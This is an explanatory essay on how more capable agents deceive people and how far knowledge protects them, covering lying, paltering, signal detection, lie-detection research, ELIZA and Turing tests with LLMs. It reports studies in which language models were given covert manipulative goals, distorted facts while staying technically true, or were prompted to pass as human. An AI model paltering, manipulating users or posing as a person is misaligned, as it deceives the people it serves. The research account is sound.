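# How a more capable agent can deceive people, and how far knowledge protects them

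## What deception is, and what makes one agent better at it than another

Deception is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. It occurs in selling, politics, fraud, war and family life. The deceiver can be a person, an organisation or, more recently, an AI system such as a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from text and is used in chatbots. The deceiver is often more capable than the listener, which here means that it has more relevant information, knows the listener well, or argues with more skill and speed. Much of the research on deception is about how far the listener's knowledge makes up for these advantages.

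Suppose a woman of sixty has £50,000 in a savings account and asks an adviser what to do with it. He recommends a managed fund. He knows that the fund takes 5% from anyone who leaves within five years, and that over the past five years it grew by 40% while a cheap fund tracking the whole market grew by 60%. He also knows her income, when she hopes to retire, and how badly she slept during the last crash. She doesn't know that he earns £1,500 if she buys. The figures are invented, but *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gave people a similar choice between two funds, with an AI model as their adviser.

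### Lying, misleading, persuading, manipulating

On the traditional definition, a person lies by telling someone else something the speaker believes to be false, intending the hearer to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) examines each condition of this definition. The adviser lies if he tells the saver that she can withdraw her money at any time without charge, believing that she can't. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a short story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by naming a cemetery as his comrade's hiding place, and the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied without deceiving anyone about where the man was.

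A statement can also be a lie when the hearer doesn't believe it, but a failed attempt to deceive is not deception. If the saver has read the terms and knows about the exit charge, the adviser has lied to her without deceiving her.

He can also deceive her without lying. "This fund has grown by 40% in five years" is true, and he believes it. But if he says it so that she will conclude the fund has done well compared with the alternatives, and she does, he has deceived her. Philosophers and psychologists call a true statement of this kind a palter. Some philosophers would also call it a lie, because they count any statement made in order to deceive as one. The narrower sense of "lie" is more helpful here, because someone who checks the adviser's sentences one at a time will catch the lie about the exit charge but miss the palter. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) lists paltering among the ways LLMs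 show disregard for truth, and *JANUS* (2026) tests how far a model with a goal distorts the picture while keeping to the facts. The adviser can also deceive her by silence, if he keeps quiet about his £1,500 in order to leave her believing that he has no stake in her choice.

The word "deliberately" is more difficult to interpret. Suppose head office told the adviser that the fund beats the market, and he believes it and passes it on. The saver now has a false belief, but many philosophers would say that the adviser made a mistake and only head office deceived anyone. A harder case is an adviser who has no idea whether the fund beats the market but says it does to help the sale. The traditional definition does not count this as deception, because it requires the deceiver to know or believe that the claim is false. The philosopher Thomas Carson proposed a definition that does count it, requiring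 only that the speaker intends the hearer to believe something false and does not believe it himself.

Intention is even harder to establish in an LLM, and researchers have mostly avoided having to settle the question. *Machine Bullshit* measures how closely a model's explicit claims follow the probability the model internally assigns to their being true. Akbulut and colleagues supplied the aim themselves by writing a covert goal into the model's instructions.

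Lying and paltering are both forms of persuasion, which is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour by communication, honest or not. Akbulut and colleagues divide persuasion by how it works. In rational persuasion, the persuader offers relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about the goal, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny. The adviser would be persuading rationally if he showed the saver both funds' returns and charges, told her about the commission, and argued that she should still prefer the managed fund because it falls less in a crash. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or undermines the target's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is then a special case of manipulation, in which the saver may reason well but starts from a false belief that the adviser has given her.

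Manipulation doesn't require deception. The adviser could truthfully remind the saver how frightened she was in the last crash, and keep ringing until she signs. One definition probably can't cover both this and the palter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each faces counterexamples. Accounts based on covert influence leave out nagging, which is hardly hidden from the person being nagged. Accounts that count every non-rational influence include graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs, which few people would call manipulative. The definition by effect on reasoning is workable, but it is contested like the others, and cases near its edge will stay arguable.

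Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. If the managed fund does very well, the saver has lost nothing by being in it, but the adviser has still deceived her. The distinction matters when reading experiments. A change in what people believe or buy does not by itself show that anyone deceived them, because an honest argument can produce the same change.

### Three advantages

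A model from consumer research helps separate the parts of the adviser's position. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) set out to describe how people use what they know about persuaders' goals and tactics to cope with persuasion attempts. The persuader, as Nielsen, Bellger and Siems describe the model in *The Washing Knowledge Model*, draws on knowledge of the topic, the target and how to persuade.

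An adviser who knows more about the subject than the saver can choose which facts to mention. He can mention the 40% and leave out the 60%, and the saver cannot tell that he left anything out. Economists call it an information asymmetry when one party knows something relevant that the other does not. In their models of communication, a sender who knows more speaks to a receiver, who then acts.

Knowing the target is a separate advantage from knowing the subject. Someone who knew nothing about funds but a lot about this saver would know to talk about safety rather than growth, and might guess which claims she would bother to check. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) adapts the idea to conversational AI, which can hold information about a user before the conversation starts and pick up more as the user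 types. How much this helps is unsettled. Akbulut and colleagues cite one set of experiments in which messages tailored to a person's psychology were markedly more persuasive, and another in which tailoring added little.

Skill and speed in arguing also matter. The skill includes knowing that people respond to scarcity and having an answer ready for each objection. Speed matters in a live conversation, though it fits awkwardly into a model built from kinds of knowledge because it isn't one. A saver who could find the flaw in an argument over a weekend may not find it before the adviser has moved on to the next argument. An LLM can draw on large amounts of information and change its manner to suit the user. It also has handicaps that a human persuader lacks, and Vonschallen and colleagues mention limited senses and limited control of movement.

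In practice, an agent can have some of these advantages and lack others. A doctor may know the subject thoroughly but argue badly, for example, and a spouse with no special information may know the target better than anyone. The advantages don't make an agent dishonest, since the best honest adviser the saver could find would have all three. They work against her in this case because the adviser gains from a sale that is bad for her.

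### What the target might know

In the model, the target also has knowledge of the topic, of persuasion and of the persuader, and each kind might help protect them from deception.

Subject knowledge is knowledge of what the deceiver makes claims about. A saver who knew how much the market had grown would recognize "40% in five years" as a poor result. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, argues more generally that a claim's plausibility depends on what the listener already knows, not just on its wording. His example is an article reporting that people detected lies with 36% accuracy. Any reader can see that this is poor, but a reader who knows the research can also see that it is three standard deviations below the average of earlier studies, and that few known mechanisms would push people below chance, so something may be wrong with the report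 itself.

Knowledge of methods is knowledge of how deceivers and persuaders work. The saver might know that sellers like to quote growth without a comparison, and ask for one, even if she has no idea what the answer should be. This knowledge is useful because she can apply it to used cars as well as funds, but she has to remember to use it at the right moment. Nielsen and colleagues cite experiments by Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani, published in 2000, in which consumers were less likely to apply what they knew about persuasion when the seller's motive was hidden and the situation demanded a lot of thought.

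Knowledge of the source means knowing who or what is speaking and what it wants. If the saver learns about the £1,500, she has a reason to discount the recommendation, but she has not learned whether any of the adviser's statements are misleading, or which ones.

### Discernment and suspicion

Saying that knowledge "protects" people can mean that it makes them better at telling true from false (discernment), or only that it makes them more likely to doubt. The two are easy to confuse because both lead people to reject more falsehoods.

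Suppose a group of people sort messages into fake and genuine. Before a training course, they flag 60% of the fakes and 20% of the genuine messages. Afterwards, they flag 80% of the fakes but also 40% of the genuine messages, so the rise in fakes caught doesn't by itself show that the course worked.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists borrowed from radar and communications engineering, gives a way to separate the two effects. Imagine that every message gives the reader some impression of fakeness. The impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for genuine messages and one, further along the scale, for fakes. The reader flags whatever exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

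d′ = z(share of fakes flagged) − z(share of genuine messages flagged)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(80%) is about 0.84. Proportions below half give the matching negative values, so z(40%) is about −0.25 and z(20%) is about −0.84. Before training, d′ is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.09. After training, it is 0.84 − (−0.25), also about 1.09. The course did not make people better at telling fakes from genuine messages. It lowered their threshold for calling a message fake, from 0.84 standard deviations above the average genuine message to 0.25.

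| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 60% | 80% |
| Genuine messages flagged | 20% | 40% |
| d′ | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Fakes missed, if 100 messages in 1,000 are fake | 40 | 20 |
| Genuine messages wrongly flagged, in the same 1,000 | 180 | 360 |

A lower threshold can still be worthwhile. When one message in ten is fake, the course saves people from 20 fakes but makes them doubt 180 more genuine messages, so it is worthwhile if missing a fake is more than nine times as bad as doubting a genuine message. That may well be true for bank transfers, but it probably isn't for the daily news.

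In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) apply the same theory to belief in false statements about politics and vaccines. They count acceptances instead of flags, which leaves d′ unchanged. They also describe myside bias, in which a person can have a stricter threshold for claims that don't suit their opinions than for claims that do. A course that only improves discernment would be unlikely to help someone whose errors come from this bias.

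Studies of actual training have had mixed results. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, reanalysed studies of games that teach players the tricks of misinformation, and found that the games did not make players better at telling true news from fake. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a course on spotting AI-generated images raised analysts' d′, a measure of how well they told AI images from real ones, by 0.36. The analysts also became slightly readier to answer "AI", but by an amount that chance could explain, even though the course showed them 50 AI images and only 7 real ones. Familiarity without training looks less useful. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people who were more familiar with fake news were somewhat more suspicious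 (a correlation of 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match), but their accuracy was hardly related to their familiarity.

### How much a statement should move the listener

Discernment describes how well people sort many messages. The saver has one recommendation in front of her and has to decide how far to believe it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, has a convenient form for this:

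posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds she gives a claim before hearing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds she should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false.

Suppose one managed fund in five would suit an investor better than a fund that tracks the market, so the prior odds that a given managed fund suits her are 1 to 4. An adviser with no stake in her choice recommends 80% of the suitable funds and 20% of the unsuitable ones. His recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 4 and brings the odds to 4 to 4, or a probability of 50%. An adviser on commission may use exactly the same words, but he recommends 90% of the suitable funds and 75% of the unsuitable ones. His recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and raises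 the probability from 20% to only about 23%.

Each kind of knowledge affects a different part of this calculation. Subject knowledge gives the saver better prior odds and lets her weigh the facts about the fund directly. Knowledge of the source and of methods helps her estimate the likelihood ratio, because she can better judge how readily this adviser would have said the same thing about a bad fund. This matters even when the statement is true, because her evidence includes both the fund's 40% growth and the adviser's choice to tell her about it, out of everything he knew.

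## Why people believe by default and detect lies poorly

The saver could also try to judge the adviser by watching him talk. Graham, in *Deception detection research*, describes a survey in which researchers asked people in 75 countries how they can tell when someone is lying. The most common answer, given by 64%, was that liars look away. Fewer than 1% mentioned the liar's motives.

### How often people catch a lie

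Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths. In a typical study, 41 judges watched 16 strangers make one statement each, lasting a little under a minute. In nearly all the studies, half the statements were lies. The judges, who had no training or equipment, were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have got them 50%. They accepted 61% of the truths but caught only 47% of the lies, because they called about 57% of all statements true.

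In signal detection terms, these averages give a d′ of about 0.2, so a typical lie struck the judges as only a fifth of a standard deviation more suspicious than a typical truth. Experience doesn't seem to help, since police officers and other professionals did no better than students. Graham also cites a pooled analysis of 2,972 judges in which confidence had no relation to accuracy. Bond and DePaulo concluded that the studies differed mainly in how suspicious the judges were, and much less in how skilled they were. In studies where the judges caught more of the lies, they also tended to judge fewer of the truths correctly (a correlation of −0.53).

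"Accuracy of Deception Judgments" concludes that people have some ability to detect lies. The difference between judges' reactions to lies and to truths is larger than about 60% of the effects in a large compilation of social psychology research. But a difference that is easy to detect across 24,000 judges can still be nearly useless to one saver trying to tell whether an adviser is lying.

Elizabeth Fricker, a philosopher who thinks that a liar's manner often gives him away, has questioned whether laboratory results apply to normal life, where liars act in bad faith and fear discovery. Graham replies that judges did about equally well with liars who had a special reason to succeed (53.3%) and liars who had none (53.4%). Levine also ran experiments that gave students something real to hide. The students played a trivia game for money with a partner who was secretly working for him. When the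 experimenter left the room, the partner suggested looking at the answers. Of the 126 students in the first version, 30 cheated, and 18 of those later denied it on camera without being told to lie. Judges who watched a selection of the recordings correctly judged 53% of the dishonest denials and 56% of the honest ones.

This is a good answer to the worry about stakes but a weaker one to the worry about normal conditions, because the judges knew almost nothing about the speakers or their situation, while listeners outside the laboratory often know a lot.

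### Wrong signs or weak signs

People might do badly because they look for the wrong signs, or because there is little to see. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, compared these explanations using a model from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It breaks the accuracy of a judgement down into three correlations:

accuracy = (how well behaviour predicts lying) × (how well behaviour predicts the judge's verdict) × (how closely the two predictions match)

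0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The 0.93 means that judges respond to roughly the right behaviour, in roughly the right proportions. Raising it to 1 would only improve their accuracy from 0.21 to 0.23. The main limit on accuracy is the 0.36, which measures how well behaviour predicts lying. In studies of other judgements, such as medical diagnosis or predicting grades, the equivalent figure averages 0.80. If behaviour predicted lying that well, the same judges would reach an accuracy of 0.47.

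Hartwig and Bond calculated the 0.93 by dividing 0.21 by the other two numbers, because they could not measure it directly. Those two numbers came from different sets of studies, and any error in them also affects the 0.93. A more direct comparison supports their result. Across 57 kinds of behaviour and impression, those that went with lying also tended to make judges suspect it (a correlation of 0.59, or 0.72 when the comparison stayed within the same studies). Judges gave weak signs too much weight. The average sign had a correlation of about 0.25 with being judged a liar, but only 0.09 with actually lying.

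People also seem to be wrong about how they judge whether someone is lying. They say they rely on eye contact, but it correlated only weakly with their verdicts (−0.15), while an impression of incompetence correlated much more strongly (0.59). Correcting people's beliefs about liars may therefore not change their judgements, and even if it did, the real signs of lying are weak. Graham reports that training people to observe behaviour has brought moderate gains at best.

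### Truth as the default

All of these figures come from people whom a researcher had asked to look for lies. Levine (2014), in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, proposed that in ordinary conversation, where nobody has asked them to do this, people take what they hear as honest unless something prompts suspicion. In his account, the possibility of a lie doesn't occur to them, rather than occurring to them and being rejected after they weigh up the speaker.

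Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, gives the example of psychology experiments in which an assistant poses as another participant. The real participants almost never suspect the lie, whereas people catch 47% of lies when a researcher has told them to expect some. If this lack of suspicion is typical, the usual laboratory figure overstates how many lies people catch in everyday life.

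In Levine's theory, triggers for suspicion include an apparent motive to lie, a dishonest manner, a story that contradicts itself or something the listener knows, and a warning from a third party. A weak trigger may not be enough. Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, describes an anonymous anthropology professor on Twitter whom a neuroscientist had invented. There were warning signs, such as one person's account answering questions sent to the other's. But people uncovered the hoax only after the neuroscientist announced that the professor had died of COVID-19.

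A capable deceiver can make each of these triggers less likely. The adviser doesn't mention his commission, so the saver sees no motive. He knows the subject well enough to tell a consistent story, and if he also knows what she knows, he can avoid claims she would recognize as false. A third party could still warn her, but the adviser may be able to close the sale before she talks to anyone.

### What suspicion costs

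Levine regards the truth default as a sensible adaptation, because most people are honest most of the time. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, gives a formula, which he developed with Hee Sun Park, for how accuracy depends on the honesty of the surroundings:

accuracy = truth accuracy × share of truths + lie accuracy × share of lies

Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly judge 61% of true statements and 47% of lies on average. At those rates, a person would judge 59.6% of all statements correctly when nine in ten are true (0.61 × 0.9 + 0.47 × 0.1), and 48.4% when only one in ten is true.

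| | Nine in ten true | Half true | One in ten true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 59.6% | 54% | 48.4% |
| Accusations of lying that are correct | 12% | 55% | 92% |
| Accuracy of someone who believes everything | 90% | 50% | 10% |

The 59.6% is higher than 54%, but well below the 90% that someone would score by believing everything. Out of 1,000 statements, the judge catches 47 of the 100 lies and wrongly accuses 351 honest speakers, or more than seven for every lie caught.

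By the same numbers, a feeling of suspicion is only weak evidence of a lie. Judges call 47% of lies and 39% of truths lies, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If the saver thinks there is a 10% chance that the adviser's next statement is a lie, and he then seems dishonest to her when he makes it, she should raise her estimate to about 12%.

The formula assumes that people judge the same way whatever the share of lies. Someone who knew that nine statements in ten were false would probably become more suspicious and do better than 48.4%. The figure is more realistic for someone who doesn't realize they are in a dishonest setting.

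Levy argues on similar grounds that people who belong to well-functioning networks of knowledge, such as academics, should keep trusting by default until they see signs of deception. No scientist has the time or expertise to check more than a small part of the work they rely on. He also expects that greater suspicion would most harm speakers whom others already tend to disbelieve. But his argument relies on the network to filter out frauds over time, and he accepts that fraud could become common enough that trusting by default would no longer be the better policy. The argument doesn't easily apply to a saver who is alone with an adviser and has to make one large decision.

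### Are people gullible?

Levine's theory draws partly on a stronger view held by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. Following Spinoza, Gilbert argued that people cannot understand a statement without at first believing it, and that rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort. In one experiment, he and his colleagues showed people invented definitions of words, then immediately told them whether each was true or false. When a distraction interrupted people at that moment, they were more likely to later remember false definitions as true, but no more likely to remember true ones as false.

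Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in 2010 that people are better defended against deception than this suggests. They used the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental checks by which people decide whom and what to believe. Their argument is partly evolutionary. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them until listening no longer benefited them. Hugo Mercier, one of the group, has since argued that people are not gullible and more often go wrong by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information.

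Research on advice gives this view some support. People who have made an estimate and then see someone else's typically move only 20–30% of the way towards it. This could be reasonable, since they know the grounds for their own estimate but not for the other one. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, a paper that Mercier co-wrote. They asked 99 people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, and then showed them their answers next to other people's. For one country, they presented the participant's real answer as someone else's, and an arbitrary number as the participant's own. About three-quarters of the participants didn't notice, and they favoured the number they thought was theirs, even though any grounds they'd originally had supported the other one.

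This is hard to reconcile with a general readiness to believe. It's less clear that it shows a defence against deception, because people might just prefer to keep the answer they have. It also applies only to people who already have an answer. Trouche and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who had no opinion yet took other people's opinions into account with little bias. The saver has no opinion about the fund before the adviser gives her one, and the judges in lie-detection experiments have no opinion about whether a stranger really enjoyed a film.

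Gilbert's effect also seems to depend on what the listener already knows. Tobias Richter and colleagues reported in 2009 that people with strong background knowledge could reject false statements even when distracted. So the claim that people always believe what they understand is probably too strong, though something like it may hold when they have no relevant knowledge to check a statement against.

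Once people start judging whether a speaker is honest, they believe some claims more readily than others, even if they know nothing about the speaker. The judges in Levine's cheating experiments believed 95% of students' honest confessions and 88% of their false ones, but only 56% of their honest denials and 47% of their dishonest ones. Belief depended much more on whether the student confessed or denied (a difference of about 40 points) than on whether the student was telling the truth (less than 10). The judges presumably reasoned that hardly anyone confesses to cheating they didn't do.

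Chris Street's adaptive lie detector theory fits this well. It holds that people use good evidence when they have it, and otherwise make an educated guess that the speaker is honest, because most speakers are. Levine and Street acknowledge in *Lie–truth judgments* that their theories make many of the same predictions, so the usual experiments do little to separate them. The experiments with a fake participant are more helpful, because Street's theory requires people to make a guess about honesty, and the real participants don't appear to make one. This favours Levine's account when nobody has raised the question of honesty, though Street's may better describe what happens once somebody has.

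Overall, people seem to resist claims that clash with their beliefs and to accept most claims they cannot assess. According to Trouche and colleagues, people overcome this resistance when the speaker seems honest and particularly competent, or offers good arguments. A more capable agent is well placed to seem honest and competent and to offer good arguments, whether or not it is honest.

### Whether distrust helps

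Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) reported in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* that making people less trusting made them worse at detecting lies. They had 93 students watch eight videos of people who denied stealing $100, half of whom had taken it. Some students had to squint, which a small pilot study had suggested makes people less trusting, and others had to open their eyes wide. The students then rated how deceptive each speaker was, from 1 to 7. Those with their eyes wide open rated liars as more deceptive than honest speakers (4.22 against 3.27), while those who squinted rated liars as less deceptive (3.27 against 4.15).

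A second study, with 54 students and different videos, added a group that was given no instructions about their eyes. Each student watched one silent clip. The squinting students rated honest speakers at 5.31 and liars at 3.19, while the group without instructions hardly distinguished between them (3.63 and 3.86). Stel and colleagues suggested that distrust makes people think more deliberately, and so rely more on mistaken beliefs about how liars behave. The students' explanations of their ratings partly supported this.

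Levine doubted both the result and the explanation. People normally do slightly better than chance at this task, rating liars about 0.4 standard deviations more deceptive than honest speakers. The squinting students erred in the opposite direction, by 0.89 standard deviations in one study and 2.09 in the other. Looking for useless signs should make people guess, which gives results near chance. To score so far below chance, the students would need signs that pointed strongly the wrong way, or an unusual set of speakers. Levine thought the speakers were a likely cause, because results can vary widely when an experiment uses only a few of them.

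Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, answered that the earlier research studied suspicion, in which people are unsure of someone's motives, whereas they had induced distrust, in which people expect bad motives. They also pointed out that people are wrong about one sign of lying. Liars tend to move their hands less, but people expect them to move their hands more, and 28% of the students mentioned hand movements. They added that they had claimed only that mistaken beliefs explained part of the effect.

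Stel and van Dijk are right that people can score below chance. Levine (2023), in *Deception detection and question effects*, found that some ways of questioning a speaker lowered observers' accuracy to about 30%, while others raised it to as much as 65%. But a weak sign that about a quarter of students mentioned seems unlikely to produce an effect of two standard deviations, and the second study had only about nine students in each of its six groups. The wide-eyed students in the first study also did far better than people usually do, at 1.07 standard deviations in the right direction, which makes it more likely that something about the particular videos exaggerated the results.

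The broader research is less dramatic, though its results are mixed. Levine and McCornack found that warning people about possible deception reduced their bias towards belief but did not remove it. In later work, suspicion made people better at recognizing lies and worse at recognizing truths, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This would happen if suspicion made people quicker to accuse others of lying without making them better at telling lies from truths. Habitual distrust may even make people worse at detecting lies. Stel and colleagues cite a study of simulated job interviews in which generally trusting people were better at spotting lies, possibly because people who avoid trusting others get less practice.

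### Cues, demeanour and content

Levine distinguishes three things a listener can use to judge whether someone is lying. A cue is a specific behaviour that an observer could count or time, such as a glance away or a speech error. Demeanour is the overall impression many cues give together, such as confidence or friendliness. Content is the meaning of what the speaker says, understood in light of the situation, the people involved and whatever else the listener knows. For instance, the number of details in a story is a cue, but whether those details make sense is a matter of content.

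Levine thinks people judge honesty mostly by demeanour, and that this is why they judge it so poorly. People seem honest when they are composed, friendly and engaged and give plausible explanations, and dishonest when they hesitate, fidget and sound unsure, but these behaviours have little to do with whether they're lying. In recordings from the cheating experiments, some students looked honest and others looked dishonest, whether or not they were telling the truth. Judges were very accurate when Levine selected students whose manner matched their honesty, and very inaccurate when he selected students whose manner didn't.

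Levine thinks judges score a few points above chance because a small number of people lie very badly. For example, if judges could read 8% of speakers perfectly and guessed about everyone else, they would be right 54% of the time. These bad liars are probably not the people a listener most needs to catch. Graham notes that bad liars learn to avoid lying, while people who seem honest learn that they can get away with it. Bernie Madoff, who ran a Ponzi scheme worth billions, seemed trustworthy even to professional investigators.

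Content can be much more useful than behaviour. Sanchez describes an experiment in which one group of observers knew only what incentives the speakers had to lie or tell the truth, and was right 97% of the time. The incentives in that experiment must have almost determined who lied, which is rarely true elsewhere, so the figure is a poor guide to how well people would do in general. It does show that people can detect lies without observing the speaker's behaviour. Outside the laboratory, too, people mostly discover lies afterwards, from evidence or from other people.

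Levine therefore recommends ignoring cues and demeanour, and finding out about the situation before questioning anyone. This advice matters even more when the deceiver shows no signs of nerves. A practised fraudster may show few, and a chatbot that communicates in text has no face or voice to show any. Their absence is a smaller loss than a listener might expect, because they are a poor guide to whether a person is lying. The greater risk is that a fluent, friendly and confident manner makes a speaker seem honest, and an LLM can write in that manner whether or not what it writes is true. But a saver who has read about the fund's exit charge can catch an adviser or chatbot that denies it, however calmly.

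## How deceivers use projection and emotion

The adviser can seem honest and sympathetic without telling the saver much about himself. If he mostly listens, she may engage in projection, attributing to him feelings, intentions or a character that come from her own mind. Projection is easiest to see when the other party has no character at all, as with a computer program from the 1960s.

### ELIZA

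Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program that could hold a typed conversation in English, and described it in *ELIZA* (1966). The program looked for a keyword in what the user had typed, split the sentence around it, and put some of the pieces into a stock phrase. If the user typed "It seems that you hate me", the program could find "you" and "me", discard "It seems that", and put "hate" into the reply "What makes you think I hate you". The same rule would work for almost any words in place of "hate". When the program found no keyword, it printed a remark such as "Please go on", or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

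In its best-known form, ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" doesn't conclude that the therapist has never heard of boats. She assumes he has a reason for asking, and may also credit him with background knowledge, insight and an ability to reason. When people talked to ELIZA, they supplied all of this themselves.

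In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum wrote about his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought this showed how well the program kept up its illusion. It isn't strong evidence, since she may not have wanted her employer to read over her shoulder. But he had also found it very hard to convince some users that ELIZA was not human, and he became alarmed. In a 1976 passage quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, he wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

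Weizenbaum's instructions helped the users delude themselves. He told them to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and to stay in the role of a patient whatever happened. When they left the role, the replies quickly got worse.

A strange reply didn't necessarily break the illusion, though. Weizenbaum observed that people often explain a puzzling remark by assuming something more about the speaker, which can raise their opinion of the speaker. He thought this could continue until the explanations became too elaborate or contradicted each other, and then their whole image of the speaker might collapse.

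### Filling in the character

In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed a more general theory of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics, motives, intentions or emotions to something that isn't human. In their account, people do this more when their knowledge of humans comes easily to mind and seems to apply, so they should anthropomorphize a program that writes fluent English more than a thermostat. People also do it more when they want to deal effectively with the thing, and when they lack a sense of connection to other people. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues argued that seeing a mind in a thing is partly a way of making sense of it.

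The theory is about machines, pets and gods, but it may also apply to financial advisers, because a stranger's mind is hidden too. Together with Weizenbaum's observations, it suggests how an agent could gain trust while revealing little.

Suppose the adviser begins by asking the saver what worries her about retirement. She says she is afraid of running out of money, as her mother did. He replies that security seems to matter more to her than growth. She assumes, as people do in ordinary conversation, that he had a reason for asking and has understood the answer. She doesn't know what he is like, so she guesses from what she does know, perhaps how she would feel in his place, and presumes that someone who noticed her fear would care about it. Now that she feels understood, she tells him more, which gives him more to repeat back to her. If he later recommends a fund with high charges, she may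 put this down to expertise she lacks and keep her good opinion of him.

By this point, she trusts a careful and sympathetic man whom she has largely invented. He has made few claims about himself, so she has little to check. He probably also seems plausible to her, because she imagined him from her own expectations.

When an adviser repeats a client's worries back to her, it should hardly change her view of his honesty, because an honest adviser and one who only wanted the commission would both do it. If each would do it in 90% of conversations, the likelihood ratio is 1, and her odds that he is honest should not change. She has learned that he was paying attention, which she could easily mistake for goodwill.

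Weizenbaum's evidence was anecdotal. The three-factor theory predicts when people will see human qualities in something, but not how much they will then trust it. Weizenbaum also did not deceive his secretary, who knew she was typing to a program. Projection becomes part of a deception when someone uses it to create a false belief, such as that a program is a person.

### Telling an LLM from a person

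Researchers have measured how easily people form that belief by using a test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, then says which is the human. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, used a simpler version in which each judge talked to one partner for five minutes. The judges mistook GPT-4, an LLM made by OpenAI, for a human 54% of the time, and ELIZA 22% of the time. They recognized actual humans only 67% of the time.

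Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, then ran Turing's three-party version with 284 people and a later model, GPT-4.5. In 73% of its games, the judge chose the model over the real person as the human. This result depended heavily on the model's instructions, which told it to act as a young introvert who used slang and knew internet culture. Without this character in its instructions, the same model won only 36% of its games.

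A machine could be more convincing than a person because the judges had no direct way to see which partner was human, and had to compare each one with their idea of how a human writes. A model with the right instructions can fit that idea better than a real student who is bored or in a hurry. One judge was 87% confident that ELIZA was the human because the actual human had been so hostile.

Judges mostly made small talk, and the reasons they gave most often for their verdicts concerned style and the flow of the conversation. They did better when they typed something bizarre or tried known tricks for making an LLM ignore its instructions. Not knowing something was also a fairly good sign that the one being judged was human. Neither the judges' knowledge of LLMs nor how often they used chatbots consistently predicted how well they did.

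Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, objected that none of the studies claiming a machine had passed the Turing test followed Turing's instructions precisely. They ran the test on GPT-4 with no time limit, and only one participant misidentified it. This suggests that people can often tell a machine from a human if they have enough time, at least when the machine is GPT-4.

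Extra time may not be enough with a newer model. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) also set no time limit, and its games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers ran the test in Finnish and expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because LLMs learn from much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Of the 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. The model had written its own instructions for passing as a human. The researchers added only that each answer should be about as long as the human's, which may have made the judges' task harder by removing a clue.

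In 23 rounds, the judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. They were using a rule that works on people: in earlier games of this type, where one person pretends to belong to another's social group, language had been the most reliable way to expose the impostor. Judges who probed the known limits of LLMs were right more often than wrong, but the difference could be due to chance.

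A sign that a deceiver can produce at will is worse than a weak sign, because it can lead people to the wrong conclusion. An agent that knows people associate slang with humans only has to use slang for them to imagine a whole person behind it.

All of these judges knew that they might be talking to a machine. Research on fraud is a better test of what happens when that question doesn't occur to people.

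### A romance-baiting scam

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger spends weeks or months becoming the victim's friend or partner, then leads the victim into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from such operations and five victims. Most of the insiders were low-level scammers, and most of these were survivors of human trafficking, whom criminal groups had forced to work in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages: Hook, Line and Sinker.

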